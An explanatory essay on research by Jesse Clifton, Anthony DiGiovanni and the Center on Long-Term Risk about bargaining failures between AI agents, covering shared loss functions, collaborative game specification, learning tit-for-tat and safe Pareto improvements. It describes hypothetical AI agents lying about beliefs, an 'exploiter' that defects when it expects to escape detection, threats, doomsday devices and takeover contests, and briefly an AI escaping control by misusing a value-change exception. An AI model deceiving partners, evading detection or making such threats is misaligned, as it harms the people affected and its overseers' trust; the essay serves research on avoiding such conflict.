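A simpler idea is for the agents to report their probabilities and take the average, but both have reasons to lie. Target wants the agreed number to be low, and Threatener wants it to be high. If Target reports 0 and Threatener reports 1, the average is 0.5 regardless of the evidence.

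Clifton instead suggests that developers agree on a loss function L, a formula that measures how badly a probability fits the data. If H is the evidence available to both agents, they use

p(H) = the value of p that makes L(p, H) smallest.

Suppose L is the squared error, and the shared record contains 20 refused threats. The threatening party carried out three of them, so the best-fitting probability is 3/20 = 0.15. This is higher than the threshold of 0.1 set by the payoffs above, so Threatener makes the threat and Target pays. Neither agent can change the result by lying about its beliefs, and the developers don't have to agree on anything else about how their agents learn.

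They still have to agree on which threats to include in the record. Perhaps only 12 of those threats came from systems like Threatener, and those systems carried out one of them. Counting only these cases gives a rate of 1/12, or about 0.083, so Threatener should not make the threat. This seemingly technical choice about data decides whether Target loses 10 or nothing, so developers may bargain over it as hard as over the resources themselves. A Threatener that expects to make many threats would also have a reason to carry out some that do it little harm, to raise the rate.

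Weak identifiability causes a further problem. The fairness and reputation models fit every ordinary ultimatum game equally well, so a loss function based only on fit gives them the same score. The developers would need a tie-breaking rule, which would act as a prior.

Target must also act on the agreed number. If its private estimate is still 0.05, it expects to lose 5 by refusing and 10 by keeping the agreement. The scheme is therefore safer if the rule determines what the agent believes, rather than what it promises to pretend. Clifton leaves open how agents would decide when to use such a procedure. He speculates that a Threatener might choose it if it thought a dangerous mismatch was likely enough.

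### Building a shared model of the game

A year after the original post, Clifton (2021) proposed a broader remedy in *Collaborative game specification*. Two agents with different private models of their situation each report a model, combine the reports into one game, and use it to reach an agreement. The combined game can include a common prior, so the method could also address disagreements like the one between Threatener and Target.

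Clifton tested a small version of the problem on "noisy Chicken", in which each agent sees the payoffs with some random error. The errors stand for different ways of estimating a model, perhaps even from the same data. By default, each agent works out which equilibrium has the largest total payoff in the game it sees, and plays its part in it. Depending on the direction of the error, that equilibrium has either player 1 or player 2 driving on while the other swerves. The agents therefore collide in a quarter of the games and both swerve in another quarter.

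With collaborative specification, the agents report what they saw, and each may distort one payoff in its own favour by up to σ (0.5 here). If their reports differ by less than 8σ, they average the reports and play the best equilibrium of the averaged game; otherwise they return to their default behaviour. This fallback is meant to discourage lying, since an agent that exaggerates too much loses the agreement. Clifton ran 1,000 replicates and treated the choice of distortion as a game between the developers, and that game had a single Nash equilibrium.

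The simulation is a useful illustration but a very easy test. Once the agents accept an averaged game, they follow the same equilibrium of the same game, so their strategies cannot conflict. The cutoff also does little to discourage lying. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, as the notation suggests, even two agents that distort by the maximum would refuse to cooperate only about once in 90,000 games. Their distortions would also cancel out in the average. The cap on distortions, rather than the cutoff, limits lying here, and real negotiators would have no such cap. Clifton says that he found the cutoff by "fiddling around" and that training would have to find a better one. A stricter cutoff would punish lies more often, but it would also break off more negotiations between honest agents.

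Both agents also maximised the sum of payoffs. If they had used different welfare functions, they could have agreed on every number in the game and still ended up in conflict. Clifton acknowledges in the overview for the Center on Long-Term Risk that the method does not solve the problem of incompatible commitments, but he thinks it gives developers a clearer target for coordination.

Real bargaining situations would be much harder to write down than a two-by-two table. Clifton suggests extracting models from agents not built with explicit ones, and training agents on demonstrations of good bargaining. He worries that such training could make a system more likely to maximise a utility function outside negotiations too, which might make it less safe in other ways.

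He also concedes that agents with a perfectly shared model can still fight, because of private information or weak commitment. To see how private information can do this, suppose both agents in the threat example agree that Threatener is a Commitment type with probability 0.3, but half of all Targets would lose 10 by giving in and the other half would lose 50. Only Target knows which kind it is. Refusing has an expected loss of 30, so Targets that would lose 10 give in and those that would lose 50 refuse. If Threatener gains 10 when Target gives in and loses 5 when it has to carry out the threat, it expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 from committing, so it commits. Half of these threats are carried out, even though the agents share every prior and are in Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Clifton's claim that a common prior always prevents threats from being carried out holds only in his simpler example,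 where Threatener has nothing else to be uncertain about.

A shared model can also be wrong. Clifton gives the example of states that underestimate how often their warning systems will falsely report a nuclear launch. They might agree to keep their weapons on sensitive triggers because war is almost impossible under their model.

Clifton concedes that collaborative specification faces both selection problems again, this time between the developers. There are many equilibria in how they could train their agents to report, combine and reject models. His formal version also assumes a common prior, in that both developers train their agents in the same range of environments and the agents meet that same range after deployment. If one company instead trained its agents mostly on commercial negotiations and another mostly on military simulations, the agents could bring different expectations about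 lying and threats to the procedure that is supposed to give them a common prior.

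## What developers could agree on, and how to limit the damage if they do not

An agreed loss function or a shared model of the game helps only if developers decide in advance how their agents will use it. Clifton's 2020 post considers three levels of agreement, from building a single agent together to sharing rules for a few dangerous encounters.

### Three levels of agreement

The fullest agreement would be for developers to build one agent that acts for all of them. No second agent could then choose a different equilibrium or hold a different prior, and nobody would have to enforce a deal between agents. The developers would still have to bargain over how much weight the agent gives to each of them, and they would have to trust whoever trains and runs it. A developer that stayed out, or secretly built its own agent, would bring both selection problems back. Clifton thought it unclear how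 likely developers were to cooperate in this way.

Developers could instead each deploy their own agent but agree on learning algorithms that maximise a shared welfare function and punish departures. Clifton and Riché (2020) built a small version of this, called learning tit-for-tat, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*. Each agent trains one policy to maximise the sum of both players' rewards and another to minimise the other player's reward. It normally uses the first policy, but when it detects a defection it punishes the other player with the second for one episode of 20 steps.

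Defections are hard to detect because agents that are still learning sometimes act oddly. An agent sees its partner's actions but not the policy behind them, so after each episode it weighs whether the partner is learning to maximise the joint reward by the agreed method or doing something else. A setting q controls how much evidence the agent needs before it punishes its partner, so an agent with q = 0.95 is more tolerant than one with q = 0.55.

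Clifton and Riché tested the algorithm in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. Two such agents learned to cooperate fully. They also built an "exploiter", which simulates the test and defects whenever it expects to escape detection. Even an exploiter that knew q eventually cooperated. Over only 4,000 steps of the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the choice of q mattered. Steady cooperation pays −1 per step in this game and mutual defection pays −2. These are the average payoffs when the exploiter assumes that it faces a tolerant agent:

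| | Player 2 suspicious | Player 2 exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 suspicious** | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| **Player 1 tolerant** | −1.21, −1.06 | −1.41, −0.98 |

The exploiter does well against a tolerant agent and badly against a suspicious one. But two suspicious agents do worse against each other than two tolerant ones, which get −1.11 each. In the only equilibrium of the full experiment, player 2's developer deploys the exploiter 12% of the time.

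This approach requires the agents to know each other's rewards, and their developers to choose the same welfare function and much the same learning method. An honest agent that learned to cooperate in a different way could look like a defector. Changing the welfare function is not simple, because the standard training method that Clifton and Riché used works for the sum of rewards but not for the Nash welfare. Both test games have only one obvious way to cooperate, so the experiments don't show what happens when developers disagree about fairness. In his 2021 overview for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton wrote that he didn't think the algorithm had much real-world applicability. He valued the paper mainly for illustrating the strategic choices involved.

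The least demanding agreement covers only the highest-stakes encounters and leaves companies free to train their agents as they like. The companies would agree on a welfare function for comparing proposals, a punishment for agents that don't follow the fairest deal, and a way to set probabilities when agents have private information. Norm-adaptive agents, which can follow several welfare functions, might make such an agreement easier to reach. The companies would also have to define which encounters are high-stakes, and an agent that expected to do better without the agreed procedure would have a reason to deny that an encounter qualified.

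Clifton concludes that developers can't judge whether an agent will behave safely without considering the agents it will meet. In the asymmetric Coin Game, a company that tested its sum-maximising agents only against each other would have missed how badly they did with inequality-averse partners. To catch such problems, the company would have to test its agents against its rivals' agents, or at least learn how those agents judge fairness and form beliefs.

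### Could developers who agree this much build one agent?

Rohin Shah doubted that agreements between these extremes would matter much. In the comments on the post, Clifton had told him that developers could coordinate to make sure their agents "know who their partner is". Shah replied that developers able to do this could simply deploy one agent instead of two. Even if they had to deploy two, they could set both agents' priors and choose their equilibrium exactly. He saw the underlying problem as agents' lack of knowledge about their partners, and added that even one well-informed agent would help a lot. For example, if everything were deterministic, a threatener that knew who its target was would never make a threat it had to carry out.

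Michael Dennis answered that a world of many agents might be inevitable, and that people might prefer such a world because it has no single point of failure and no single developer holds all the power. He also thought that developers might be able to communicate enough to settle some matters but far too little to cover every situation their agents could face. Agents could then know a lot about each other and still fail to coordinate.

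Dennis's reply seems logically right to me. The dinner example supports it, because Ana and Ben know each other's payoffs perfectly and can still go to different restaurants.

Shah could say that they don't know each other's choices, but "knowing your partner" then means little more than having already coordinated. Trying to find out can also hurt an agent, because it may face higher demands if it looks at its rival's commitments before making its own, as in DiGiovanni's example of Alice and Bob.

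Shah also worried that talk of priors and equilibria encourages solutions that work only for optimal agents. He argued that agreeing on a welfare function is already a rule of thumb, so it is odd to assume perfect optimisation afterwards. Clifton replied that he knew of no standard of optimal play that did not depend on the other players, so something has to select among the equilibria. Dennis distinguished coordinating in advance from coping when coordination fails, and thought both would sometimes be necessary.

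### Leaving the problem to more capable AI

Another objection is that AI systems capable of catastrophic conflict will also be clever enough to avoid it, or that aligned AI assistants will solve the problem for us. Clifton's overview for the Center on Long-Term Risk accepts much of this. He expects superintelligent agents to find ways to cooperate often, and thinks that people with aligned superhuman assistants will be better placed to work on the problem. But he gives several reasons not to wait:

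- alignment may fail before such assistants exist;
- early aligned systems will have to bargain over the design of their successors, and could lock in bad ways of bargaining;
- developers may jump straight to very capable systems without using weaker ones to help;
- competition may leave the systems little time to work out how to cooperate.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni returned to the objection in a series of posts, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022). Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, might overcome some causes of war that human states have failed to overcome. Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that AGIs could let rivals inspect copies of them, or could build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty.

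These abilities may arrive too late, because early systems might be able to start a war before they can design a trustworthy successor. Building more transparent systems could also put a developer behind in a race. For very complex systems, working out how willing they are to fight might take too much computation. Partial progress could do harm, since an agent whose commitments are more credible may make more threats.

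Incompatible commitments can occur even if agents can prove anything about themselves. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of a resource, and each must commit to demanding 60 or 40 before it sees the other's commitment. If both demand 60, they fight and each gets 0. Demanding 40 always yields 40, while demanding 60 yields 60 if the other demands 40. An AI that thinks the other will demand 40 with probability 0.7 expects 0.7 × 60 = 42 from demanding 60, which is more than 40. If both AIs think so, both demand 60 and get nothing. Each has chosen correctly given its beliefs, and more intelligence would help only if it improved those beliefs.

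This counters the claim that intelligence guarantees peace, but it doesn't show that conflict is likely. Clifton and colleagues also accept that people should leave some questions to aligned assistants and concentrate on mistakes that could not be undone.

### Replacing a disaster with a smaller loss

Agents could also commit to a fallback in case their demands clash. CLR now focuses on a kind of fallback called a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer formalised. Agents don't need to agree on what is fair to use an SPI. It changes how they bargain so that all of them end up at least as well off as they would have been without it, whatever their original strategies were.

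DiGiovanni gives an example in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (CLR, April 2026). Agents A and B are negotiating over the values of a successor AI. A demands a 50% share for its own values. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. These demands add up to 130%, so B triggers the device.

Suppose both agents use renegotiation programs. They make the same demands as before, but if the demands clash, each proposes that they both attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. Their proposals match, so they do this instead. If only one of them uses such a program, the outcome does not change.

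To put numbers on this, let each percentage point be worth 1 to the agent that gets it, the doomsday device −100 to each agent and the takeover contest −10 to each:

| A's demand | B's demand | Original programs | Renegotiation programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | −100, −100 | −10, −10 |
| 20 | 80 | 20, 80 | 20, 80 |
| 50 | 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

Renegotiation makes both agents better off when their demands clash and changes nothing when they don't. Neither agent has to lower its demand, so neither becomes easier to exploit. The simulated war in Powell's territorial dispute can also be an SPI if both countries bargain as before and use the simulation only when bargaining fails.

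Surrogate goals apply a similar idea to threats. An agent adopts an additional goal, such as preventing anyone from pressing a harmless button, and responds to threats against that goal as it would to threats against what it really values. In the earlier threat example, Threatener could threaten to press the button instead. Target would be just as likely to give in, and Threatener would gain just as much if Target did. Threatener would also lose less by pressing the button than by carrying out the original threat. If Target refused, Threatener would press the button, which would do no harm.

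A surrogate goal doesn't prevent extortion, because Target can still lose 10 by giving in. The goal also works only if Threatener believes that Target will take the button as seriously as the original threat. Otherwise, Threatener has a reason to go back to threatening what Target really cares about.

### Why agents might not use these methods

An SPI is safe only if the agents' demands stay the same, and making conflict less harmful may tempt them to demand more. Suppose B thinks there is a 75% chance that A will demand 20 and a 25% chance that A will demand 50. B can get 50 for certain by demanding 50. If a clash would set off the doomsday device, demanding 80 has an expected value of 0.75 × 80 − 0.25 × 100 = 35, so B demands 50. If B expects renegotiation to limit the loss from a clash to 10, demanding 80 has an expected value of 0.75 × 80 − 0.25 × 10 = 57.5, so B demands 80. If A then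 demands 50, both get −10 instead of 50, or −100 if A does not use a renegotiation program.

DiGiovanni considers two conditions that could prevent this. "Participation independence" means that B makes the same demand as it would if A did not take part in the SPI. "Foreknowledge independence" means that B makes the same demand as it would if it had known beforehand that A would not take part. If B demands 80 because it expects renegotiation, and sticks to 80 whatever A does, it meets the first condition but not the second. Researchers have not settled whether agents need to meet both, but this example is a good argument for the second, stricter condition.

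Agents may also prefer different SPIs. If A proposes a takeover contest and B proposes a lottery that favours B, their proposals don't match and B triggers the doomsday device. This is called the SPI selection problem. It is the equilibrium selection problem again, but the agents are choosing between fallbacks instead of agreements.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) offers a partial solution. Each agent accepts a set of fallbacks but limits how good they can be for the other side. A stubborn rival should get no more from a fallback than it would have got by conceding everything, so the offer doesn't reward stubbornness. Under certain assumptions, each agent prefers to use programs that do this, and none ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. In the example, conceding everything is worth 0, so this guarantee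 would rule out both the doomsday device and the takeover contest. The agents could still lose everything they were bargaining over.

The result depends on what the agents believe about each other. A must expect that its willingness to use an SPI won't make B bargain harder. The argument for this is that A can withhold the fallback if B does, so B has no reason to. But B may decide how hard to bargain based on crude information, such as whether A uses SPIs at all. Agents with unsuitable priors about each other might therefore reject an SPI that would have benefited both. The 2024 algorithm is also open to exploitation because it offers a fallback unconditionally. DiGiovanni thinks that making the offer conditional would probably fix this but has yet to confirm it. The proof also assumes that agents commit simultaneously and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different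 commitments.

Early commitments can rule out SPIs. For example, if developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, it could not adopt a surrogate goal after a war between AIs had killed everyone who could approve one. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans, and thinks it would add little risk of misalignment. Safety teams may well disagree, because an AI trying to escape control could misuse the exception. Surrogate goals may also fail unless an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments.

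### CLR's work since Clifton stepped down

Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in January 2025. According to CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor became research director, though Taylor left that August. CLR then focused its research on how language models acquire harmful personas and how to get AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). In February 2026 it held a workshop on what AI companies could do about SPIs. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that outside participants stressed the need for clearer concepts and for tests of unambiguously bad behaviour.

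The April agenda includes tests that would check whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer options, fail to suggest a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) when one is clearly advisable, or misunderstand what an SPI is. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) plans to test models in conversations first, then in negotiations between AI agents. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) later described the workflow, the next steps and what should count as a clear failure. CLR expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and is unsure how much it can learn about future models from current ones.

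CLR is also preparing to hand some of the research to AI. In April, DiGiovanni said that current models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with substantial context, but that the range of tasks they could help with might grow quickly. CLR is building a benchmark to track this.

CLR's requests to AI companies are much more modest than the agreements in Clifton's post. It wants them to avoid commitments that would rule out SPIs when this is easy to do, and suggests simple measures such as including good material about SPIs in training data. A company can do these things without waiting for its rivals, although an SPI like the one between A and B still needs both agents to take part. CLR said in its summer update that "very limited capacity" was holding the work back, and planned a four-week online course for August to train more people.
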